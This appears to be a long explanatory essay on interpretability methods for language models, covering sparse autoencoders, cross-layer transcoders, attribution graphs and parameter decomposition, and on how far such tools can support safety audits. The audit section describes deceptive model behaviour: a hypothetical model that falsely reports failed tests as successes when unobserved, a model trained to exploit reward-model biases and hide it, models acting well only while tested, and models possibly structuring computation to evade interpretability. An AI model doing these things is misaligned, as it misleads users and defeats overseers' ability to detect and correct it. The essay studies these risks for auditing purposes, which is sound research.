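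In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) compared entries with the language model's weights, without using any text, to find out what the entries do. They multiplied each entry's decoder direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activation into a score for every possible next token. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones the entry directly makes more likely. For one entry in Gemma 2 9B, they include "trusted", "distrust" and "mistrust". An entry passed their test if its top ten tokens had similar spellings and similar representations in the model, and if its effect was concentrated on a few tokens.

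On average across layers, about 24% of entries passed in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B. The exact percentages don't mean much, because Liu and Deng set each cutoff at the median for one chosen layer, but the pattern across layers hardly changed when they moved the cutoffs. In both Gemma models, more entries passed in the first and last layers than in the middle. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost none passed in the earliest layers and over half did in the last. Many early entries in Llama aligned with particular input tokens, which suggests that they detect words rather than predict them.

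For entries that passed the test, the weights were a good guide to what the entry does. Liu and Deng took text on which one of these entries was strongly active, set the entry to zero, and measured the change in the score of its top token. They did the same with an entry that had failed the test but contributed equally to the activation. The change was larger for the entry that had passed in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for entries that had passed, and between 0.02 and 0.13 for those that had failed.

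An entry that failed this test may still have a specific function. Its effect on the output may depend on later layers, which the test skips. It may also affect attention by changing which earlier tokens the model takes information from. Liu and Deng point out that an entry can affect attention without corresponding to any recognisable token on either side. A list of passages that activate the entry wouldn't show this effect, so its usual label would be at best a partial explanation.

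### Features of the activations or features of the model?

A dictionary may also contain entries for things the network doesn't use. This is the main argument of *activation space interpretability may be doomed*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. It distinguishes features of the activations, which allow the shortest description of the data at one layer, from features of the model, which allow the simplest description of the model's whole calculation. An SAE is trained to find the first kind, which can differ from the second.

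In the essay's simplest example, a model receives two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and treats them as unrelated, but every pair in the data lies on a complicated curve. An SAE trained on the model's activations would probably learn entries for stretches of that curve, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model had discovered the relationship. Real text contains a huge number of relationships like this, and no model can have learned to use them all.

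The model's own method of calculation can also produce structure that it never uses. The essay describes an MLP with ten neurons that together approximate $x^2$. A version with three neurons is enough to see the problem:

$$x^2 \approx \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2)$$

This is exact when $x$ is 0, 1, 2 or 3. At $x = 3$, the neurons hold $(3, 2, 1)$ and the total is $3 + 4 + 2 = 9$. The next layer receives only this total, so only one direction in the three-dimensional space, $(1, 2, 2)$, affects it. An SAE might learn accurately labelled entries for small, medium and large values of $x$, but none for $x^2$. Here we can read the right direction from the output weights. Finding it would be much harder in a layer whose 40,000 neurons computed 80,000 functions at once, with each function spread over ten neurons and each neuron involved in about twenty functions.

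One commenter on the essay objected that researchers can check whether the model uses an entry by changing it and watching the output. This test would expose entries with no effect, such as those for the unused curve, but it's less good at distinguishing the model's own direction from a similar one. Another commenter thought the exact features matter less than the essay suggests, because a reader who learns that the model represents red squares and red circles can work out how it responds to red, even if the model stores colour and shape separately. The reply was that this argument would also justify using neurons, and that the activations of a single layer don't contain enough information to choose a better division.

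The example of $x^2$ seems particularly convincing because it applies even to a dictionary with no error. But *activation space interpretability may be doomed* doesn't estimate how often real SAEs make these mistakes, and the reply to one comment acknowledges that the paper's argument isn't decisive. The paper proposes using information from several layers at once or studying the weights directly, and researchers have since tried both.

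### Putting the rule into the dictionary

Transcoders are the simplest way to include some of the computation, because they predict an MLP's output from its input. In the example with $a$ and $b$, a transcoder entry could give both inputs a weight of 1 and have an offset of −1, so it would contain the rule as well as the result.

A transcoder might not contain the right rule, though. Training only rewards it for predicting the output, and if $a$ and $b$ were always 0 or 1, weights of 2 and 2 with an offset of −3 would predict the output just as well. Ordinary transcoders also have the problem of unused structure. If an MLP rotated the points on a curve, a transcoder might divide the curve into segments and predict where each one went, even though the MLP treated every segment the same way.

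The most ambitious use of transcoders so far is by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*. These Anthropic researchers used a cross-layer transcoder, in which an entry reads the activation at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. The strengths of the entries at layer $\ell$ are

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell})$$

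where $x^\ell$ is the activation and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The predicted MLP output adds up contributions from this layer and all earlier ones:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

If a network repeats or gradually builds up the same information over several layers, this design can describe it with one entry instead of one per layer, which shortens the resulting explanations. The largest versions had 10 million entries for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

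Ameisen and colleagues then replaced all of the model's MLPs with the transcoder's predictions and kept the original attention layers. They call the result a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. This test was harder than ordinary text because the researchers used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Even so, the replacement isn't close to equivalent to the original. Each layer's errors change the input to the next, so they can build up.

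### What the error nodes carry

To study a particular prompt, the researchers correct the replacement model so that its activations and output exactly match the original model's on that prompt. They run the original model, record the transcoder's error at every layer and token, and add those errors to the replacement model. They also fix the attention patterns, and the numbers the model uses to rescale its activations, at their values from the original run.

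With all this fixed, each entry's input is a simple sum. An earlier entry $s$ contributes

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

to entry $t$, where $a_s$ is its strength and $w_{s \to t}$ is a weight that combines all the direct routes between them. The researchers draw these contributions as a network of nodes and arrows, called an attribution graph, which runs from the prompt's tokens through the active entries to the predicted word.

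The graph also includes the recorded errors as error nodes, which have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones. If an entry's input is 5, with 3 from other entries and 2 from error nodes, a reader can trace the 3 back towards the prompt, but the 2 is unexplained. The exact match with the original model is no evidence that the explanation is complete, because an untrained transcoder would also match exactly if its error nodes supplied the whole output.

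Attention is the other large omission. A graph shows what information attention moved between tokens, but not why the model moved it. In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has clear paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for writing each word's first letter, but "National" seems to have almost no influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends, which the method can't show.

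The two models could produce identical outputs and still work differently, as the three rules for "a and b" showed. Ameisen and colleagues therefore changed entries' strengths in the original model and found that the effects generally agreed with the graph, with some exceptions. In the companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the Anthropic team reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

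### Results from 2026

Researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have replicated and extended this work, according to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring dictionaries. Newer studies also measure how much a graph depends on error nodes. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) does this with two scores. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that doesn't come from error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence between the prompt and the output that never passes through an error node. The best transcoder in the study scored 0.90 for completeness but only 0.62 for replacement, averaged over 100 prompts.

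The gap makes sense because small omissions compound. If 90% of the influence at each step comes from nodes with an explanation, then after five steps only $0.9^5$, or 59%, is explained all the way back. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a set of open tools for training cross-layer transcoders, reports higher scores of about 0.95 and 0.8 on GPT-2 and a small Llama model. Together, the two studies suggest that 20% to 40% of the influence passes through something the dictionary can't account for.

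Other results depend heavily on the prompts and on how much of the model the researchers replace. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a replacement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters chose the same next token as the original 98.7% of the time. But the prompts came from the study's own tasks and were probably much more uniform than the diverse text that gave 50%. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026), image models worked almost normally when transcoders replaced only the late layers, but got worse when transcoders replaced every layer for every part of the image. A good score on one layer or one task is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary could replace the whole network.

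Even a graph with no error nodes would describe only one prompt. On a prompt where only $a$ is on, the entry for "a and b" is inactive, so it isn't in the graph. The graph therefore doesn't show that adding $b$ would switch it on. To learn that rule, a reader would need the weights between entries, which apply to every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues found these weights often harder to interpret than the graphs, because many connect unrelated entries. They were still able to use the weights to explain how the model adds small numbers.

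### Taking the weights apart

If training stores a network's mechanisms in its weights, the weights are a natural place to look for them. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) gives this as the motivation for parameter decomposition, which divides the weights, rather than the activations, into parts.

The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, split all of a network's weights into components that added up to the original. It estimated each component's effect on each input and used only the few with the largest effects. This took a lot of memory, because every component was as large as the network. Stochastic parameter decomposition uses much smaller pieces. It writes each weight matrix as a sum

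$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top$$

in which piece $c$ measures how much of the activation lies along one direction, $V_c$, and writes a proportional amount along another, $U_c$. If an activation has nothing along $V_c$, then deleting the piece makes no difference on that input. A second network learns to predict how necessary each piece is on each input, with a value $g_c$ between 0 and 1. A related method, local loss landscape decomposition, also looks for directions in the weights, but does so by reconstructing gradients, which describe how the output would change if the weights did.

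In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended the stochastic method to a complete language model. Training multiplies each piece by a number between $g_c$ and 1, which leaves necessary pieces unchanged but can weaken or delete unnecessary ones in any combination. The output should stay the same throughout. The earlier method chose these numbers at random, and the new one also searches for the combination that changes the output most.

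The requirement that unnecessary pieces be harmless whether they are on or off is meant to rule out lookup tables. Suppose that a matrix simply copies its input, and that two texts have the activations $(3, 4)$ and $(4, 3)$. We could give each text its own piece, pointing in the direction of its activation, and call the other piece unnecessary. With only its own piece on, the first text correctly gives $(3, 4)$. If the second text's piece is also on, the result is about $(6.8, 6.9)$, so this solution fails in training. A piece for each axis copies both activations correctly, with no unnecessary pieces to interfere.

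Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a small model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They allowed 38,912 pieces. About 10,000 of these came into use, and an average of 205 were necessary on each token. The table shows how well the model predicts text with different pieces switched on. The last column gives the share of its training that the original model had completed when it predicted text equally well.

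| Pieces switched on | Prediction loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Necessary pieces and random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 27% |
| Every piece with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Every piece with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The pieces add up to nearly the whole model, but the ones supposedly needed for a given input don't reproduce its behaviour well on their own. The result is roughly comparable to the 10% that Gao and colleagues reported for GPT-4, although they replaced only one layer of a much larger model. The pieces damaged the small model's predictions less than transcoders trained on it in the standard way, given the same number of active parts. That clear lead disappeared when the researchers trained the methods on matching objectives.

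The decomposition explains some of what circuit tracing leaves out. A transformer determines where a token attends by comparing its query vector with the key vectors of other tokens, in several parallel heads. One attention layer used only 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces, which leaves 720 pairs to examine. One pair makes the model attend to recent tokens, and deleting its query piece greatly reduced that attention. Another query piece responds to forms of "to be" and works with a key piece for words like "there" and "it", so the pair seems to detect phrases such as "there is". Most of these pieces are spread across all the heads, which may be why studying one head at a time often gives unclear results.

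The researchers also tested whether they could change the model by editing a piece. They chose one active after the first character of an emoticon, such as a colon, and changed the direction it writes to so that it would produce the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. A full account should make it possible to predict the effects of edits like this. However, this was a favourable case, and a conventional method trained on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects.

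### A finite list of mechanisms

Parameter decomposition also produces a finite labelled list, but each item is something the network does with its activations instead of something it represents. This helps with some objections to feature dictionaries. A network that follows the knight's rule without representing it must still have weights that produce legal moves, and those weights would be in the list. But the rule might be spread over hundreds of items, none of which would naturally be labelled "how knights move".

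Splitting also looks like less of a problem. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained decompositions with between half and four times the original number of pieces, each decomposition used about 6,500 to 7,000, though they counted pieces in use slightly differently in this test. The transcoders they trained for comparison used almost every available entry. The researchers report similar results on every model they have tried, including toy models with known mechanisms. This is the strongest evidence so far that a method can stop adding items by itself, but all these models are tiny by current standards.

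The decomposition also leaves error unexplained, though in a different form. When a search looked for damaging combinations of supposedly unnecessary pieces to delete, the model's output changed moderately after 20 search steps and drastically after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a good decomposition has to survive every such search, since deleting exactly the right pieces could exploit tiny effects that never matter otherwise. But they don't know how much robustness is enough. Without enough, explanations of separate inputs may not combine into an explanation of the whole model.

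Labelling the pieces is also still difficult. Some seem to do two unrelated jobs, one when the activation points along their direction and another when it points the opposite way. The automatic labels did not show that two query pieces respond mainly to a position near the start of the text. Weights also don't have meanings of their own. A commenter on *activation space interpretability may be doomed* gave the example of a network that separates A from B. However well we understand its weights, we can't say whether it is safe until we look at its inputs and activations to learn what A and B are.

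The list of pieces still leaves out the offset and the ReLU, which produce the "and" in the rule for "a and b". The weights that feed $c$ form a single piece that computes $a + b$, which is 1 when only one feature is on and 2 when both are. Deleting this piece changes the result only when both are on, because otherwise $c$ is 0 anyway. We could therefore label the piece "a or b", based on when it responds, or "a and b", based on when deleting it changes the result.

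In a real network, many pieces can write to the same neuron, and each one's effect depends on what the others write. Bushnaq and colleagues found early signs that these interactions are simpler than they could have been, but they call the evidence far from definitive. They also say that their graphs, like those of circuit tracing, show how strongly one part influences another but not the function that connects them. Nobody could calculate the model's output from such a graph alone.

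## What can a safety audit conclude from an incomplete dictionary?

A safety auditor needs to know whether a model will do something harmful, such as deceiving its users, in untested situations. She doesn't need to calculate the model's output from its features. Some researchers hoped she could predict harmful behaviour by going through every feature in a complete dictionary. Real dictionaries are incomplete, and what she can conclude from one depends mostly on whether her search finds anything.

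### Checking every feature

People would like to be able to say that a model will never lie or never manipulate anyone, and Olah starts from the fact that such claims cover every possible input. Machine learning usually measures average performance on a sample, which is weak evidence about the worst case or about inputs unlike the sample. Nobody can test every input, but a model might have a manageable number of features. Olah suggests that having all of them would give researchers "a hook to enumerate over", and so a way to study "all model behavior" in some sense. He adds that the task might be easier because only deliberate failures matter, but he doesn't know how to define those.

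Elhage and colleagues had set out the idea at more length in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They also saw that its simplest version, checking that a model has no feature for deception, is the wrong test. A model that predicts text has to represent deception, because novels and court reports describe people deceiving each other. The auditor would have to show something subtler, for example that the deception features play no part in the circuits that produce the model's answers about its own actions.

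To show this by enumeration, she needs three things:

1. The dictionary contains every feature through which the model could deceive someone.
2. The labels let her recognise those features, including on unusual inputs.
3. She knows how features affect one another and the output, so she can rule out deception that arises from features that look harmless.

The first requirement is completeness, which depends on something close to the strong feature hypothesis being true. This is why *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* questions enumeration as a safety strategy. A dictionary of activations could also be the wrong list to check if it contains features of the activations rather than of the model.

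The usual label scores are a poor guide to the second requirement. Lewis Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out in 2025 that researchers typically average the scores of a random sample of entries, which gives a rare entry as much weight as one that is active all the time. Suppose 990 of a dictionary's 1,000 entries have accurate labels, and the 10 with inaccurate labels supply half of the total activity. The average score would be excellent, but an auditor reading the labels would misunderstand half of that activity. The team therefore looked at weighting each entry's score by how often the entry is active.

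The third requirement is easy to overlook. A model that writes and tests software might have one feature that is active when a test has failed and another that is active when no person will read the results. An honest model might need to represent both facts. But if the model reports success whenever both features are active, it is deceiving its users, and an auditor couldn't tell this from the labels. She would have to find the rule that connects the two features. Attribution graphs show some of these connections, but much of the influence in them passes through error nodes, so she couldn't rule out a connection that the graph doesn't show.

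### Finding something and finding nothing

Suppose an auditor finds a dictionary entry that seems to be active when a model flatters its users. She can turn the entry down in those conversations and see whether the flattery stops. If it does, the entry's direction contributes to the flattery, and discovering more features can't change that result. The result also doesn't depend on the entry's label being right, because anyone can see the flattery in the model's answers.

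Turning an entry up is weaker evidence. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recalls in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that when the company turned up the Golden Gate Bridge entry in a version of Claude, the model began to mention the bridge in unrelated conversations. This showed that the entry could make the model talk about the bridge, not that the model tended to do so without the change. Likewise, if turning up a deception entry makes a model lie, the auditor has learned that it can lie, which she probably already knew, but not that it lies when the entry is left alone.

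A successful intervention doesn't show that the problem is gone. If the flattery stops when the auditor turns down one dictionary entry, another feature might still cause it in conversations she didn't try. The claim that a repaired model no longer flatters anyone covers every input, so it needs the same coverage as the original enumeration.

If the search finds nothing, the result is worth only as much as the search. Let $\pi$ be the probability, before the search, that the model has a certain kind of dangerous feature, and let $c$ be the chance that the search would find such a feature if it existed. Assuming no false alarms, the probability after an unsuccessful search is

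$$\frac{\pi(1-c)}{1-\pi c}$$

The table shows the results for a starting probability of 10%.

| Chance that the search would find the feature | Probability that it exists after finding nothing |
|---|---|
| 3% | 9.7% |
| 60% | 4.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.11% |
| 99.99% | 0.001% |

The first row roughly describes an audit using the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, if dangerous features are no easier to find than others. Amodei writes that Anthropic found over 30 million features in that model, and that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. Finding no dangerous features among about 3% of the total is hardly evidence that the model has none. An auditor is more likely to find a feature that is often active, since dictionaries learn common features first, and less likely to find one for something the model does once in a billion tokens.

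The labels and the auditor can also fail. If the dictionary has a 90% chance of containing the feature, the label has an 80% chance of being accurate, and the auditor has a 70% chance of realising that an accurate label describes something dangerous, the search has about a 50% chance of succeeding.

Researchers have not directly measured $c$ for a real model, and explained variance can't replace it. A feature that is active on one token in a billion would account for only about a billionth of the total variance, even if it made up the whole activation on that token. A dictionary that explained 99.99% of the variance, far more than any real one does, could still lack 100,000 such features.

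### What a billion clean tokens rule out

An auditor can put a number on one kind of negative result. Suppose she runs a model on a billion tokens of text while watching for some event, such as strong activity in an entry for deceiving the user, and never sees it. If the event happens on a share $p$ of tokens, independently each time, the chance of seeing none in $n$ tokens is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing a clean sample is

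$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

So with 95% confidence, the event happens at most 3 times per billion tokens. If a popular model handles ten trillion tokens, that rate allows up to 30,000 cases. To lower the limit to 3 cases, the auditor would have to check ten trillion tokens, as much text as the deployment itself.

Real tokens aren't independent, which makes the bound weaker. If her billion tokens come from a million conversations of 1,000 tokens each, and a model deceives the user either throughout a conversation or not at all, she has only a million independent observations. The limit is then 3 deceptive conversations per million. At that rate, the same deployment would have 30,000 deceptive conversations, containing 30 million tokens.

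The calculation also assumes that the entry is active every time the event happens. If it is active in only a share $s$ of those cases, the limit rises to $3/(sn)$. An entry with gaps like those Chanin and colleagues found might miss one case in five, which makes little difference to the limit. An entry that is active in only a tenth of the cases raises the limit to 300,000. If the dictionary has no entry for the event, $s$ is zero and the sample gives no limit, because the auditor would see nothing however often the event happened.

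Even with a perfect detector, an audit can set an upper limit on how often a model misbehaves only for text like the sample it tested. A prompt that causes misbehavior might occur once in a trillion conversations until someone posts it online, and then thousands of times a day.

A dictionary tells a safety auditor most about behaviour that she could also have found by sampling, because an SAE learns its entries from sampled activations. In principle, a complete list of a model's features would let her find a dangerous one without ever coming across an input that activates it. But a feature that was never active in the SAE's sample won't get an entry, however wide the SAE is. Rare features may be missing too, since Templeton and colleagues assume that an SAE needs some fixed number of examples of a concept to learn it. If that number were 1,000, then a sample of 8 billion activations, the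 size that Bricken and colleagues used, would be too small for any feature active on fewer than about one token in 8 million.

An incomplete dictionary can still help an auditor recognise when a model is concealing something, because an entry might be active even when the concealment isn't obvious from the output. Researchers have tried using dictionaries this way on models with known problems.

### Looking for a hidden objective

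Companies often train language models using a reward model, a second network that scores responses in place of human raters. Reward models have systematic biases, and a language model can learn to exploit them instead of giving good answers. In an Anthropic experiment known as the auditing game, researchers trained a model to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta et al., 2025) recounts that four human teams then investigated the model. According to Amodei, multiple teams worked out what was wrong, and some of them used interpretability tools productively.

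This is encouraging evidence that dictionaries can help an auditor find something. It isn't clear how much they contributed, because semantic search, which finds texts by their meaning and needs no dictionary, also worked well in the game. The game wasn't designed to test negative findings, either. The teams knew that something was wrong with the model, because their task was to find it. In a real audit, a team that found nothing would have to decide whether to keep looking or declare the model safe.

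More games would help, because planted problems let auditors estimate the chance that a search succeeds. By the same arithmetic as for clean tokens, auditors would have to find 29 out of 29 planted problems to show with 95% confidence that a method finds at least 90% of problems. To show that it finds at least 99% of them, they would have to find 299 out of 299. Each game would need its own model and teams who didn't know the answer, and the estimate would apply only to problems like the planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues have released an open replication of the model as a testbed for auditing methods, which makes it easier to start.

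*43 SAE Features Differentiate Concealment from Confession*, a small unreviewed study, applied a publicly available SAE to Anthropic's open-source deceptive model and compared responses in which the model concealed its behaviour with responses in which it confessed. Forty-three entries differed between the two groups after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests. The study used this correction because, with thousands of entries, some will differ by luck. With 50,000 entries, a difference would pass only if it had less than a one-in-a-million chance of arising by luck.

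The result held up in separate releases of the data when the analysis used only the model's responses, but the difference disappeared when it pooled whole conversations. Comparison with the model before its deceptive training suggested that the training had created some of the differences but had only strengthened others, which reflected existing patterns in the language. So the entries carry information about concealment in this model. But the study started from responses already known to be concealing something, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't have those.

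### A simple probe does better

Smith and colleagues tested dictionaries on a more practical task, detecting when a user wants help with something harmful. They compared SAE entries with a linear probe trained directly on the activations of the chat-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B. They expected the probe to do well on text like its training data because it can use everything in the activation. But they thought a classifier using a few interpretable entries might do better on unfamiliar text, because fewer inputs give it less opportunity to learn accidental patterns.

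The researchers made the text unfamiliar by using jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. The training data included four jailbreaks, such as an instruction to play a role. The final test included two others, along with requests from different sources. The researchers also disguised harmless requests as harmful ones, for example by asking how many words a dangerous instruction contained. The training data had 4,046 examples and the final test had 3,850.

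The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. No single SAE entry could even fit the training data. A combination of about 20 entries could, and did well on new examples of the same kind, but was distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. The researchers wondered if the SAE's training data had included too little chat, so they trained it further on conversations, which closed only about half of the gap.

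An auditor who searched the dictionary for a single entry that reliably detects harmful intent wouldn't find one. She might conclude that the model doesn't represent its users' intentions, even though a weighted sum of the activation's numbers detects harmful intent almost every time.

Smith and colleagues suggest that the SAE may have failed to learn a feature for harmful intent, or that the model has no such feature and the probe combines many others, as a probe for "red" could add up the neurons for every red shape. The difference hardly matters for a filter that blocks harmful requests, but it matters a lot for enumeration, because the auditor needs to know which combinations of entries to check.

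The researchers also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. This probe did significantly worse on the unfamiliar examples, so the reconstructions had lost information about harmful intent.

Kantamneni and colleagues got similar results on 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that SAE probes don't consistently beat the baselines, even when the classifiers have little training data or some of it is mislabelled. It adds that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks people care about. An auditor therefore shouldn't assume that a dictionary with lower reconstruction loss is better at detecting danger.

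### Concepts nobody thought to look for

Researchers can train a probe only for a concept they already know and have examples of. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that the difference between looking for known concepts and discovering unknown ones explains most of the conflicting results about SAEs. SAEs did badly in tasks where researchers chose a concept first and then tried to detect it or make the model express it. They have done better when researchers used them to find the concept, such as what makes people click on a headline or what a model represents while it adds two numbers.

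A good probe on the full activation should be hard to beat, because the SAE calculates its strengths from that activation. They can't contain any information about a concept that the activation lacks, and they may contain less. But a probe can't produce a list of concepts that its user hadn't thought of. Peng, Movva and colleagues count a concept as "unknown" even if it is familiar, as long as its relevance hasn't been recognized. For example, a researcher may understand surprise and still not know that it predicts clicks. They propose using SAEs in audits to find unexpected concepts that bias a model's outputs. They also note that SAEs have started to do better on some tasks with known concepts.

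Smith and colleagues' experiment includes an example of this kind of discovery. Their harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections, and the SAE entries showed that the collections were formatted differently. For instance, prompts from one collection were more likely to end in brackets, so a probe could have learned to detect brackets instead of harm. The researchers removed such differences before comparing the methods. The SAE did worse in the comparison, but it had helped improve it. The researchers think they could have found the differences without an SAE, given more time.

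A dictionary doesn't have to be complete to help an auditor find suspicious concepts. If it leads her to ten, she can test each by ordinary means, and the ones that hold up are real. But she can't tell from these results whether the network has other suspicious concepts.

### Can a large error serve as a warning?

The auditor can't see what a dictionary lacks, but she can measure its reconstruction error on each input. If the error is large, she might infer that the labels don't describe what the network is computing on that input.

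In the simplest cases, an auditor can catch a misleading label by monitoring reconstruction error. For example, the diagonal entry for French legal text reconstructed a French love letter so badly that an auditor monitoring the error would have noticed before trusting the label.

In a real model, the normal error is much larger. Suppose activations have a squared length of 100 and a dictionary explains 85% of the variance, so the typical squared error is about 15. A missing feature with strength 2, at right angles to the rest of the error, raises this to 19. If the error on ordinary tokens ranges from 5 to 40, an auditor wouldn't notice the increase. She could narrow the range by comparing each error with the size expected for that activation, since the linear formulas that Engels and colleagues fitted predicted most of the variation in error size. Even then, only a strong missing feature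 would stand out.

Reconstruction error also fails as a warning when the dictionary contains all the right parts. In the example of the model that tests software, both features have entries, so the error is zero even on the input where the model deceives its users. A small error shows that the entries account for the activation, but not that their combination is safe.

False alarms would also be a problem, because most unusual text is harmless. If the auditor investigated the 1% of tokens with the largest errors, a deployment of ten trillion tokens would give her 100 billion alarms. Even if those included all 30,000 harmful cases that her clean sample could not rule out, only about one alarm in 3.3 million would be real. She would need a second test to decide which alarms to investigate. A large error therefore seems more useful for deciding where to distrust a dictionary's labels than for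 finding dangerous behaviour.

The direction of the reconstruction error could reveal more than its size. Smith and colleagues' reconstructions lost information about harmful intent, and that information must be somewhere in the difference between the activation and its reconstruction. But an auditor would need a probe trained on labelled examples to read it, so she would again have to know what she was looking for.

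### How reliable could interpretability become?

Amodei is among the most optimistic about what audits could achieve. He would like to give a model something like a brain scan, with a high chance of revealing problems such as deception, power-seeking and weaknesses to jailbreaks. He expects these scans to be a key part of how Anthropic tests and deploys its most capable models. Anthropic aims for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. In his 2025 essay, Amodei says he would bet strongly that within five to ten years it will reliably diagnose even very advanced models. He grants that knowing all of a model's concepts and circuits wouldn't by itself reduce any risk, because people still have to work out how to use that knowledge.

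An incomplete dictionary can be enough to detect most problems, which is a much weaker aim than showing that a model will never lie. But an audit that finds no problems this way can't certify the model as safe. In the earlier calculation, a search with a 60% chance of detecting a dangerous feature found none, and this lowered the probability that the model had one only from 10% to 4.3%.

Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team and is one of Smith's co-authors, used to think that interpretability was a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, meaning ones with something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) explains why he changed his mind. He doubts that interpretability or tests of a model's behaviour will reach that standard for systems far more intelligent than people, unless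 there are major breakthroughs. His reasons are that researchers' tools miss things, that there is no ground truth to check the results against, and that a capable model might learn to organise its calculations so that researchers can't read them with these tools. He is more optimistic about showing that a model is misaligned than about showing that it isn't, and asks whether the second would require understanding 90% of the model, 99% or 99.99%.

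One reader replied that understanding 99.9% of a model would be enough, because people could then build a system from the parts they understood and leave out the remaining 0.1%, along with any deception in it. Nanda agreed in principle, provided "understand" was defined strictly enough. But an SAE's reconstruction can carry information that isn't in its labels. For example, an entry labelled "French" might normally have a strength of 3.00, but 3.01 when some hidden condition holds, and later layers could respond to the difference. A system built from the entries could then still respond to the hidden condition, even if every label was accurate. Replacing the strengths with ones predicted from the labels, as Gao and colleagues propose, would remove such signals but probably make the model perform much worse. Nanda was also unsure what might emerge from combining many parts that each make sense,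 which is the third requirement for enumeration. Another reader estimated that existing explanations account for only about 20% to 50% of the small parts of models they address.

Barez and colleagues think it is unclear whether current methods can deal with the failures that behavioural tests miss, and they warn that guarantees based on incomplete understanding could fail unexpectedly.

Neither Nanda nor Barez and colleagues conclude that auditors should stop using these tools. Behavioural tests also have serious weaknesses, since a model that recognises a test can behave well until it is over. Nanda recommends combining several imperfect checks. If a behavioural test catches 80% of problems and a search of the model's features independently catches 80%, together they catch 96%. Even a search that is less accurate than the test is worth having if it catches some of the problems the test misses.

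Using both checks helps less if they tend to miss the same problems, and not at all if they always do. Olah raised this concern about using AI to automate interpretability, and therefore hoped that people could do the analysis themselves, though he accepted that large models might make this impossible. Language models already write most dictionary labels, so if an auditor also uses a language model to judge the behavioural tests, both checks could miss the same problems.
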